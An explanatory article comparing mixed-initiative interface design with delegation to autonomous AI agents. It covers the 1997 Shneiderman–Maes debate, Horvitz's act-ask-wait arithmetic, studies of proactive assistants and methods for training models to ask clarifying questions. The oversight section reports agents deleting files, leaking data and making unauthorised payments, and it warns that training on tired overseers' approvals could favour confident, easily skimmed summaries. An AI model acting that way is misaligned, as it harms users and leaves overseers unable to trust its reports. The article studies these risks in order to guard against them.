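# Mixed-initiative design as an alternative to autonomous agents

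## What mixed-initiative design is and what it is meant to protect

In a mixed-initiative system, a person and a computer program work on the same thing and either can take the lead. Initiative means control over what happens next, including who proposes a step, who carries it out, who asks questions and who interrupts. In an ordinary drawing program, the person has all the initiative, since nothing moves until she moves it. A mixed-initiative drawing program might suggest a layout or start straightening the margins, and she can accept the change, alter it or stop it halfway. The computer scientist Marti Hearst, introducing the 1999 essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best "at the most appropriate time".

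Agents are now a strong alternative to mixed-initiative systems. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing files or using a browser. People mostly delegate to agents. They state a goal, leave the agent to work, and judge mainly the finished result. The same AI model can be used either way, and the difference is who makes the decisions between the request and the result. Advocates of mixed initiative want the person to keep a good share of those decisions so that the work is better, the person remains its author, and someone notices when the AI goes wrong.

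### One web page, three designs

Suppose a designer has to make a web page for a bakery, with photographs, a menu, opening hours and an order form.

If she has only direct tools, she works by direct manipulation, which means she acts on the visible object itself and the effects are immediate and reversible. She can drag a photograph, watch the text flow round it, and drag it back if she dislikes the result. She makes every choice on the page, but she also has to do all the work, including resizing forty photographs and building a form whose code she may not know how to write.

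Under a mixed-initiative design, she sketches the top of the page and the program offers two ways to continue. She picks one, moves the menu up and asks for a form. The program finds two different sets of opening hours in the bakery's notes and prompts her to choose the correct one. It resizes the photographs without prompting her, because she can undo that with a keystroke.

With full delegation, she writes a paragraph describing the page, attaches the files and goes to lunch. She comes back to a finished page, possibly a better one than she would have made. The agent also found the two sets of opening hours and chose one without asking her.

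Real products blur these distinctions, and delegation leaves people with more to do than the lunch example suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, distinguishes four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run and reviewing what it did. Even when they could set limits, developers felt that they had little control over how the agent worked. The term "mixed initiative" also covers a good deal of software that takes little initiative. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 systems for exploring data through charts, coded 207 agents in them, and found that the software agents had low autonomy. In that field, at least, research on sharing initiative concerns agents much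 less autonomous than the one that built the bakery's page over lunch.

### From a tutoring program to the debate of 1997

*AI in CAI* (Carbonell, 1970) described an early form of mixed-initiative design called SCHOLAR, a set of teaching programs that held a conversation with a student in which either could ask or answer questions. James Allen of the University of Rochester later spent years on mixed-initiative planning systems, in which a person and a program work out a plan together. His 1999 essay classified the issues that mixed-initiative dialogues raise.

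By then there was a wider dispute over what computer interfaces should become. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who built software agents, at two conferences in early 1997. Their *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He argued that people who can see what they are working on and predict what each action will do feel in control and take responsibility for the outcome, while talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the machine. He also thought that people looking at data find things nobody would have programmed an agent to look for. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the days each had waited for a decision on treatment. It showed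 at a glance how many cases had overrun the 25-day limit, along with some odd lines that looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests in a single county on a single day. His claim about responsibility has held up, although his view of what software can notice has aged badly. ACM (1997), the computing society behind the second conference, summarized his side's case in its press release by saying that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

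Maes answered that direct manipulation had been designed for a different kind of computing. Twenty years earlier, one person used one machine, and every file was where that person had put it. The web was vast and unstructured, it changed by the hour, and most of its new users had no training. Adding sliders to the interface would not make it manageable. An agent, as Maes defined it, has information about its user's habits, acts without being asked, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change.

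Maes and Shneiderman ended up agreeing more than the billing of their debates suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He accepted adaptive machinery that users don't see, such as a car engine that adjusts its own fuel mixture, as long as the pedal does what the driver expects. A mishap at the second debate illustrated his remaining worry. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague borrowed the camera during the session without knowing how it chose its target, and most of the pictures showed blurred speakers in front of a sharp poster. Shneiderman put the blame partly on himself for not explaining the camera, partly on the colleague who used it, and perhaps on the manufacturer.

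Two years later, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining the two approaches from the start. Horvitz thought interface agents guessed badly at what people wanted, acted at bad times, and gave people few ways to steer them or repair the results. His twelve principles include asking the user when a doubt matters, making the service easy to summon and dismiss, and doing less but doing it correctly when unsure. LookOut, his test system at Microsoft, read a newly opened email for signs of a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct, depending on how likely the user was to want one and how much harm a wrong guess would do. If it could not determine the day, it opened the calendar to the right week and left the rest to the user.

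### Why one scale of autonomy misleads

One way to compare these designs is to place them on a scale from manual to automatic. The best-known such scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels of automation, given here in the later wording that most people cite. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 up, the computer acts on its own. It always reports afterwards at 7, reports only if asked at 8, and reports only if it decides to at 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

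The problem appears when we try to assign a level to the bakery page. The designer might write the plan and have an agent build the page piece by piece, submitting each piece for her approval. Or the agent might write the plan as well and ask her to approve each change to each file. Both count as level 5, but if she wrote the plan, she knows what the page is for and can tell when a piece departs from it, whereas if the agent wrote it, she is approving parts of an idea that was never hers.

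In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each can have its own level of automation. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the type of automation as the part of human information processing that the machine supports, and the level as the division of control between person and machine. A program could gather and rank every photograph of the bakery, yet leave the choice to the designer. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it.

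Their four functions end with action, though. Someone still has to check the finished page, which means gathering information, analysing it and deciding again. For agents that build whole things, it is more useful to ask who plans, who does the work and who checks it.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats human control and computer automation as two separate axes, so a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets a surgeon cut more precisely. Airbags and pacemakers need full automation because there is no time for anyone to intervene, while piano playing needs none because people do it for the sake of playing. Too much automation and too much human control can both be dangerous. The designers of an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX were so sure of it that they left it out of the manual, and trains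 without automatic speed limits let drivers take curves too fast. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent overview of the field, calls these two failures over-automation and over-control.

Adding human control as a second axis is an improvement, but the term covers as many different things as "autonomy" did. Shneiderman counts lifts among the highly automated devices whose users think of themselves as operating them, though a lift passenger chooses only the floor. By that standard, a designer who types a goal and gets the page she wanted is also in control, and "human control" no longer distinguishes mixed initiative from delegation.

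### The argument from oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues for keeping people involved in the work, based more on safety than on craft. It starts from a premise that most regulators and companies share, which is that agents make serious mistakes, so a human should oversee them. Reading the finished output does not reliably reveal those mistakes. Testers also cannot cover every sequence of steps beforehand, because the appeal of an agent is that nobody has to specify the steps. So the oversight has to happen while the agent runs.

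The person overseeing an agent is usually its user, who has her own job to finish. A designer trying to finish a page by five o'clock, for example, must also check that the agent is working safely. The agent produces plans, tool calls and pages of reasoning faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that its plan accurately describes what it will do. Repeated requests for permission make her even less attentive. She also gets less practice at the work, which she needs to understand in order to step in. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer" and trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators least prepared for the emergencies that need them.

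They also describe a potential effect on training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval, and a tired overseer approves quickly. If developers count those approvals as success, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next overseer even less careful.

The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from related settings, including older automation, essay writing with a chatbot, and programmers' accounts of their own wandering attention. It considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a document. This is a good answer about mental load but a weaker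 one about whether the damage lasts, which would take long studies of people who oversee agents for a living to establish. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, did not wait for such studies before setting design rules. Its chapter *Automation* requires an active role for users at any level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it.

Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are mixed-initiative features, though not labeled as such. The user might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose whether to see it at all. The agent might finish a sensible unit of work and then show all the changes together. Other remedies are rules for employers: breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues insist that better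 tools alone are not enough. They also concede that users may dislike the designs that make them rely less on AI.

### The argument for delegation

Many people would be glad to be out of the loop. Maes told the 1997 audience that even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing its engine, she still would not repair it. She did not mind that this meant never learning about cars, because she wanted to learn about other things.

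The plainest benefit of delegating to an agent is the time it saves. Kasbah, a marketplace from her laboratory, let a user tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD for $12, go no lower than $9, take up to two months and bargain hard until the end. Few people would spend two months haggling over ten dollars themselves, so consulting the seller about every offer would have defeated the purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, likewise argues that oversight in general can be expensive and can undercut the ability to work autonomously that makes agents worth having.

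Some work would never get done without an autonomous agent. The bakery's forty photographs should have written descriptions for blind visitors, but if the designer must write or approve each one, she may well skip the job. Forty descriptions, three of them clumsy, are better than none. Comparing the agent's work with a careful person's is therefore misleading, because no careful person was going to do the job.

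Delegation also supplies skill that the user lacks. A baker making a web page without a designer cannot usefully share the initiative over its code, and repeated prompts to choose a layout method do not help someone who does not understand the question. Designers of mixed-initiative systems tend to assume that the user can contribute at each turn. Maes raised this issue in 1997, pointing out that Shneiderman's examples involved professionals working with well-ordered data, while hers involved untrained people on the web.

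The car repair analogy holds only if a competent mechanic is available and the owner can tell whether the car now runs. The baker can see that the page looks right, but not whether the order form exposes her customers' addresses. Maes acknowledged this limit and said she had deliberately worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending a dull web page. Mitchell and colleagues list more serious mistakes, including deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments. Maes's argument largely holds for minor mistakes, but for serious ones it depends on how often agents make them and who would notice.

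### Three claims to test

At the end of the 1997 debate, Shneiderman begged both camps to stop arguing about whose systems were friendlier and to measure real people doing real tasks. For mixed-initiative design, that means testing three separate claims that its advocates often treat as one.

One argument for mixed-initiative design is that sharing the initiative gives better results, meaning a better page or an equally good one sooner. Whether this is true depends on what the shared work is compared with. A designer working with a program may easily do better than a designer working alone and still do worse than an agent would have done without her.

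Mixed-initiative design is also meant to preserve authorship. Researchers usually measure this by questionnaire, as psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, but that feeling may not match who actually shaped the work. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) distinguish agency, which is starting an action on purpose and directing it towards a goal, from control, which is the means of carrying it out. A designer who adjusts every slider on a page that the software conceived has plenty of control but little agency, while one who dictates the whole concept and touches nothing has plenty of agency but little control.

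One claim for mixed-initiative design is that people who take part in the work detect and correct more errors. Effective oversight here means finding and fixing the faults that are present, so feeling careful or having a long record of approvals does not count. The hard cases are silent defects, which no visible warning or failed test reveals, such as an order form that loses every order placed after six in the evening. An experimenter can measure how well people catch these defects only by knowing beforehand where they are.

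A design can succeed on one of these claims and fail on another. The designer who has gone back and forth with the program over every heading may end up with a handsome page that she rightly regards as hers, without ever having tested the form. The second and third claims can also conflict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, separating roles so that whoever oversees an agent does not also benefit from having its output approved. An author who oversees the agent always benefits from that approval.

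## How a system decides to act, ask or wait

A mixed-initiative system has to decide when to act, ask or wait. People switch it off if it interrupts too often and get little use from it if it hardly ever does. Horvitz's email assistant, LookOut, is still a good example of how a system can make this decision, because Horvitz published the whole decision rule and it takes only a few lines of algebra. Today's systems are much better at guessing what people want, but they still have to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against a missed chance to help and the annoyance of a question.

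### Inside LookOut

When the user opened a message, LookOut processed the header, subject line and body, and a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something. Horvitz had trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time. It calculated relative dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It also recognised phrases such as "later in the week" and "grab lunch".

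LookOut asked first when the probability was moderate. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for "yeah" or "go away". If the user didn't reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for a reply when the probability was high or when the microphone picked up a "hmmm".

Horvitz treated when LookOut should make its offer as a separate problem, and logged how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar on their own. They spent longer on longer messages, until the time levelled off beyond a certain length. LookOut used a curve fitted to these times to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading, and it could fit a new curve to each user.

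LookOut also kept learning from its users. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as an example of one relevant to scheduling. This provided a steady supply of training data without extra work from the user, but the data recorded only what people did, not whether they would have welcomed help. Someone who meant to arrange a lunch but forgot would have counted as uninterested, even though LookOut could have helped them.

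### The threshold for acting

Suppose LookOut opens a draft appointment that the user doesn't want. She loses something compared with being left alone, perhaps a few seconds and her train of thought. Call that loss *a*. If LookOut stays silent when she does want an appointment, she has to find the day and type in the details herself. Call that loss *b*. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the appointment. On average, acting then costs (1 − *p*) × *a* and silence costs *p* × *b*, so acting is the better bet when

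*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, which rearranges to *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The threshold is therefore *p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two losses are equal, the program should act whenever the probability that the user has the goal is above 0.5. If an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a missed chance, it should act only when that probability is above 0.9. Horvitz pointed out that the losses change with the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task and less when she has a large screen. A missed chance matters more when she is in a hurry.

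Asking the user is a third option, besides acting and waiting, and it needs its own values. The following numbers are made up for illustration, where 1 is the best outcome.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Stay silent | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the program can't ask, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, so it should act when *p* is above 0.56. If it can ask, the average value is *p* for acting, 1 − 0.8*p* for staying silent, and 0.7 + 0.1*p* for asking. To get the highest average, the program should stay silent when *p* is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. For an email with a probability of 0.6, acting is worth 0.6, silence 0.52 and asking 0.76.

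Suppose the program sends invitations to everyone named in the email instead of opening a draft. A mistake is much more embarrassing, so a wrong action scores −4 instead of 0. Acting is now worth 5*p* − 4, which exceeds the value of asking only when *p* is above 0.96. The lower threshold stays at 0.33 because the values of asking and silence have not changed. At a probability of 0.85, the program should therefore fill in a draft without asking but ask before it sends anything, and the same arithmetic underlies prompts before other risky actions.

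### How far to trust the arithmetic

The values assigned to outcomes, such as 0 for an unwanted window and 0.7 for a question, are guesses. LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly, but they would have been guessing too. Some guesses matter less than others. If *a* doubles from 1 to 2, the threshold for acting when the system cannot ask rises only from 0.56 to 0.71.

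The decision is more sensitive to the value assigned to a question. In the table, asking lowers the user's utility by 0.2 when she wants the appointment and by 0.3 when she doesn't. If every question lowered it by another 0.1, the range of probabilities in which the program should ask would shrink by half, to between 0.44 and 0.67. If every question lowered it by another 0.2, asking would never be better than both of the alternatives. A designer who slightly underestimates how annoying questions are will therefore build a program that asks far too many. The rule also treats each question as if it were the only one that day, although the tenth interruption of an afternoon probably bothers the user more than the first.

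The probabilities can also be wrong. Half of the examples in LookOut's training set concerned scheduling, but the share in most people's inboxes is much smaller. If the true share is one in ten, an email that the classifier scores at 0.8 really has a probability of about 0.31, because the score is based on a share of one half. With the values in the table, the program would fill in an appointment when it should have done nothing. Learning from the user's own mail would reduce this error over time.

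Inaccurate probabilities do the most harm when mistakes are serious, because the threshold for acting is then close to 1. In the invitation example, a program that reports a probability of 0.97 but is right only 90% of the time will act and score 0.5 on average, whereas asking would have scored 0.79. A developer needs to watch hundreds of cases to tell whether a program is right 96% or 93% of the time.

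Horvitz's paper explains LookOut's design but does not report a trial of whether people worked better with it. Better evidence on timing comes from recent experiments, most of them with programmers.

### What people do with uninvited help

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write code for 40 minutes, half of the time with an ordinary chatbot and half with an assistant that also made suggestions unasked. The assistant made suggestions when a student had paused for five seconds, at most once every 20 seconds, and immediately if a program failed. Students passed 12 to 18% more of the tests with the proactive assistant, depending on its version. A more insistent version could make suggestions every five seconds instead of every 20, and made five at a time instead of three. Students using it still passed about 12% more tests than with the chatbot, but only 47% preferred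 it to the chatbot, compared with 90% for the calmer version.

The gain in tests passed is weaker evidence for sharing the initiative than it appears. The proactive assistant could see the student's code and the ordinary chatbot could not, so some of the benefit may have come from not having to copy and paste. The suggestions also came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The fall in preference is harder to dismiss, and it fits the arithmetic above, since students got useful help but many still felt that it took too much attention.

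*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison. In the study, 18 people programmed with three versions of the same assistant. One only replied to the user, one volunteered help, and one volunteered help while showing its own cursor so that people could see where it was working. People took about 17 minutes per task, with no significant difference between versions. They understood each reply faster when the assistant was proactive, in about 19 seconds rather than 35. But they rated the disruption at 4.6 out of 7 for the version that volunteered help without a cursor, compared with 1.6 for the version that only replied. The version with a cursor was rated 3.8, but the difference between the two proactive versions is small enough to be chance.

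Pu and colleagues recorded 398 uninvited offers of help to programmers. The programmers took up 53% of them, found 12% disruptive, and ignored or missed the rest. The offers worked best after a programmer had changed several lines at once or had run the program, when people were ready for feedback. Pauses were a poor cue. Participants said they had often been thinking hard during them, although the designers had assumed that an idle programmer had attention to spare.

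*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 15 professional developers, who spent five days working on their own projects with an assistant that offered to improve their code. They engaged with 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of the offers that came just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits, and one developer compared these offers to advertising.

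By Horvitz's rule, the moment after a commit may be a better time to offer help than the moment after a rejected edit. A developer who rejects an edit wanted something and didn't get it, but she is also in the middle of a thought and has just seen the AI fail at this task. An interruption disrupts her more then, and the help is probably worth less. After a commit she may need help less urgently, but an interruption disrupts her little. If this reading is right, good timing depends at least as much on how disruptive an interruption is as on guessing the goal, and a better model of what people want will not fix bad timing by itself.

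Kuo and colleagues also found that developers responded to uninvited suggestions in 45 seconds on average, against 101 seconds for suggestions they had requested. They took this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to absorb, but the uninvited suggestions might also have been simpler, or developers might have read them less carefully. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable. The researchers did not collect the code, for privacy reasons, so the study cannot show whether the code improved.

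Another approach is to let people decide in advance when the program should step in. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 66 people playing Rush Hour, a puzzle where players slide cars around a grid to let a red one out. Each player started a puzzle with $3 and lost one cent for every second and five cents for every move the AI made. What remained counted towards a bonus. One group could press a button for help. A second group set a timer before each puzzle, and help arrived after the chosen number of idle seconds. The third group had no help. The helper was an algorithm that always found the shortest solution, so the two kinds of help differed only in how they started.

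All three groups got about equally far with the puzzles. Those with help wasted fewer moves, but the group without it finished with more money than the timer group, so the help was not worth its price. People rated the timer's help 5.0 out of 7 for helpfulness and the button's 4.1, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.097, where *p* here is the usual measure of how easily chance could produce such a gap). It became significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help, or for how far they had got. The kind of help could have affected both, so the adjusted result is weak evidence that people prefer timers.

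The puzzle study suggests when a pause is a useful cue. Before pressing the button, players typically paused for longer than they did before about 92% of their other moves, which suggests that they were stuck. Players in the timer group had also chosen how long a pause had to be to count as a request. Programmers have not agreed to be interrupted in this way if their assistant's designer chose the length of the pause.

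### Why language models tend to answer at once

LookOut had explicit thresholds that its designer or user could change. A language model usually has none. Its tendency to ask or answer comes from training, which usually favours answering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to make a model helpful, developers reward the model for replies that people prefer, scoring each reply by itself. A question tends to score lower than an answer based on plausible assumptions, which looks useful immediately, even if the conversation would have ended better with the question.

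*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes the function straight away, but also makes it convert the text to lower case and delete common words such as "the", neither of which the user wanted. The paper's own model first asks how the user wants the text split. A judge who scores each reply for helpfulness prefers the one with the code. A test of the code gives both replies zero, since one contains the wrong function and the other contains none. The question scores clearly higher only when the scoring includes the next couple of turns, in which the user answers and the model writes the right function.

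### CollabLLM step by step

Wu and colleagues wanted to reward a reply for its later effects, so they had to estimate what would happen after it. They took a conversation in progress, generated several possible replies to the user's last message, and had a second language model play the user and continue the conversation from each reply for up to two more turns. They gave the simulated user the goal but instructed it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort. They sampled three continuations of each reply because the conversation could go in different directions.

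They then scored each conversation as a whole:

score = success at the task − penalty for length + interactivity

The success score was based on comparing the final product with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The length penalty grew with the amount of text the user had to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rated interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for a reply was the average score of the three continuations that followed it. A question could now earn a high reward if its answer led to a better result, while a pointless question reduced the reward by making the conversation longer.

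Finally, the researchers trained the model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. In one method, they showed it pairs of replies to the same message and trained it to make the higher-scoring reply more likely. In another, it produced replies during training, and the reward directly made those replies more or less likely.

In tests with simulated users, CollabLLM did on average 18.5% better at the tasks than the best comparison model. That is a relative gain from a low base. On the maths problems, for example, its accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the same underlying model with instructions to be proactive. The interactivity rating rose by 46%, but a language model gave that rating, and CollabLLM's training had rewarded high ratings from the same kind of judge.

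The study with real people is more informative. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original model and finished 10.4% sooner. They finished 15.6% sooner than those using the model instructed to ask questions. That model seemed to ask without weighing whether a question was worth the user's time, and one user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Participants also rated their own documents more highly with CollabLLM, but the study had no independent readers to check those ratings.

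Training taught the model partly when to ask for clarification and partly just to ask more often. Wu and colleagues tested it on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions that differed from its training tasks. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when necessary, the training helps only when about a third or more of all questions are ambiguous, so a user who writes careful requests would be better off with the original model.

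### Working out the value of a question

A newer approach returns to Horvitz's arithmetic and has the model work out the value of a question before asking it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that needs no extra training. A language model first lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then proposes questions, simulates how the user would answer under each interpretation, and estimates how much better its next action would be with that answer. It subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting immediately.

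This improves on the fixed value for "ask" in the table above, because the value of a question now depends on what the system would do with the answer. It also differs from choosing the question that would reduce uncertainty most. An assistant planning a birthday dinner may be very unsure of the user's favourite colour, but knowing it would not change the menu.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on planning household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences. It satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had trained for this task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It even scored around six points higher than an assistant that always asked. In a second test, on ambiguous questions, the simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer. The method often answered at once, since a wrong answer followed by a correction gives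 the same information as a question. LookOut's draft appointments worked similarly, because the user could see the guess and fix it.

Models that reason at length before replying do not seem to arrive at this policy on their own. In the same experiments, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when the researchers let them reason for longer. Longer reasoning alone therefore does not justify expecting more capable models to consult people at the right moments.

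None of this covers handing work back to the user, as LookOut did when it could not determine the day. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the user delegates every physical action in the household tasks to the assistant. The assistant can ask whether she likes onions but cannot suggest that she season the soup herself.

### What simulated users cannot show

Most of this training depends on language models to simulate users, because nobody can hire enough people to answer millions of questions. The simulated users are often idealized. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which rewards models for the information their questions obtain, the simulated user has full access to the true intention behind each request and never changes during training. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a model to question the user before another agent begins a long research task, and it treats the user's intention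 as hidden but fixed throughout the conversation.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents perform when they receive only part of what a user says. They trained small models to handle shop and booking requests, then randomly deleted sentences from a simulated user's replies before the agent saw them. The simulated user did not know that anything was missing. With about 40% of sentences deleted, agents trained with a perfectly clear user typically succeeded 11 to 13 percentage points less often. Training agents on the incomplete replies did not reliably help.

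When the researchers warned the agents that replies might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after a gap, but their success rate barely changed. They were bad at telling what was missing, and they flagged as absent about half of the details they had already received. A single request at the right point recovered far more than a request after every gap. Bao and colleagues got better results with a method that makes the agent write down, before each step, what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. The training then compares attempts that reached the same situation. On the booking tasks, this raised the smaller model's success rate with unclear users from 72.0% to 76.8%.

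Deleting sentences makes a task only mildly difficult, since the simulated user still knows what she wants and answers every question. Real people get fed up and ignore questions, as they ignored or missed about a third of the offers that Pu and colleagues recorded. Only a test with people could reveal that preference for a useful assistant would drop from 90% to 47% when it spoke up more often. A length penalty accounts for the user's reading and typing, but it would not have predicted that drop.

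A simulated user also starts with a fixed goal. In CollabLLM's document task, it reads the finished article it is supposed to want and steers the assistant towards it. The designer of the bakery's page, who has no finished version to consult, may discover what she wants by rejecting a draft or by being asked a question that gives her an idea. The simulations cannot show which would serve her better.

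## Controls for steering what a generator makes

In steerable generation, a person can move the output towards what they want through controls, edits or constraints. The text prompt is the most common control, but it works poorly for changing one detail while keeping the rest. Suppose the bakery's designer has asked an image generator for a picture of the shop window at dawn. She likes the loaves but wants a green awning, so she types "make the awning green". The next picture has a green awning, but it also has different loaves and a new street lamp.

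### Why a prompt is a weak control

The designer could point at the awning in half a second, but with a prompt she has to describe it. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) compares prompting with using an ordinary drawing program, where a person selects an object and then chooses a command. A prompt has to convey both the object and the command in one sentence, and the model may misread either. Many things are also hard to put into words, such as a drawing style that someone recognises at once but can't name. *Maestro* (2025), which presents a system for refining prompts automatically, notes that prompts with the same meaning can produce drastically different images. People therefore generate, compare and reword until they get something acceptable.

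A new prompt may also change parts that the person wanted to keep. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured this for text in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which made each text a point in a four-dimensional space and each request a move in some direction. A model can move too far or not far enough in the requested direction, and it can also move sideways, at right angles to it. They measured side effects by dividing the sideways movement by the total movement. If a user asks only for more formality, and the model raises both formality and length by 0.3, the total movement is about 0.42 and the score is 0.71.

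The best of the Llama models tested had a median score of 0.72, meaning that in a typical rewrite it changed things nobody had mentioned about as much as the things the user had asked for. Larger models were better at judging how far to go, but side effects remained common in every model family. Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the closest one did help, which suggests that the models could often write the right text but did not do so when asked. Some of this drift may not bother anyone, since formal writing is usually harder to read. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may drift less.

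### Five other controls

Designers of mixed-initiative tools have tried several alternatives to typing another prompt.

| Control | What the person supplies | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | A position on a scale, such as happy to sad | One quality, if it works as labelled | Ideally everything else |
| Regenerating a region | A selection, often with a short prompt | The selected part | Everything outside it |
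| Sketch or structural condition | A drawing, outline or depth map, with a prompt | Colour, texture and style | The layout, approximately |
| Choosing among variations | A choice | Whatever the variations differ in | Whatever they share |
| Editing an object directly | A click, drag or deletion | That object | The other objects |

These controls differ in how firmly they protect the rest of the work. When someone selects a phrase in DirectGPT, the program replaces it with a blank, asks the model to fill the blank, and inserts the answer itself, so the model cannot change the surrounding text. An image mask works similarly, by marking the area to regenerate.

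Structural conditions, such as outlines and depth, are a looser form of control. *AI-Instruments* (Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues, 2025) uses ControlNet, an add-on that lets an image generator follow outlines, depth or a rough scribble as well as a prompt. To repaint a castle in watercolour without moving its towers, the program gives the castle's outlines and depth more weight. This makes the generator more likely to keep the old layout but does not guarantee it. Sliders don't guarantee a result either, and their side effects are harder to predict.

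### Steering a music model

In an early study of these controls, *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 people, most with no training in composition, use a model that filled the gaps in a short piece for four voices. The model gave them too much at once. One participant could hear that something was off but couldn't find the wrong note among several new voices. Another wrote a dark, suspenseful opening, but the model continued it with music better suited to an upscale restaurant.

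The researchers then built Cococo, a music editor with four steering tools. Voice lanes let the user choose which voices the model should write, and for which stretch of the piece. A pair of sliders adjusted the music from happy to sad and from conventional to surprising. Another slider made the new notes more or less like an example. The fourth tool let the user listen to several alternatives before choosing one.

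The happy–sad slider works by adjusting the model's probabilities for each note:

adjusted probability ∝ model's probability × slider's preference

Suppose the model gives E a probability of 0.6, E flat 0.3 and F 0.1. The user moves the slider towards "sad", which here sets preferences of 0.1 for E, 0.8 for E flat and 0.1 for F. Multiplying each probability by its preference and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives E about 0.19, E flat 0.77 and F 0.03. Without any retraining, E flat is now the most likely note, but the others remain possible, so the model can still choose one that fits the surrounding music much better.

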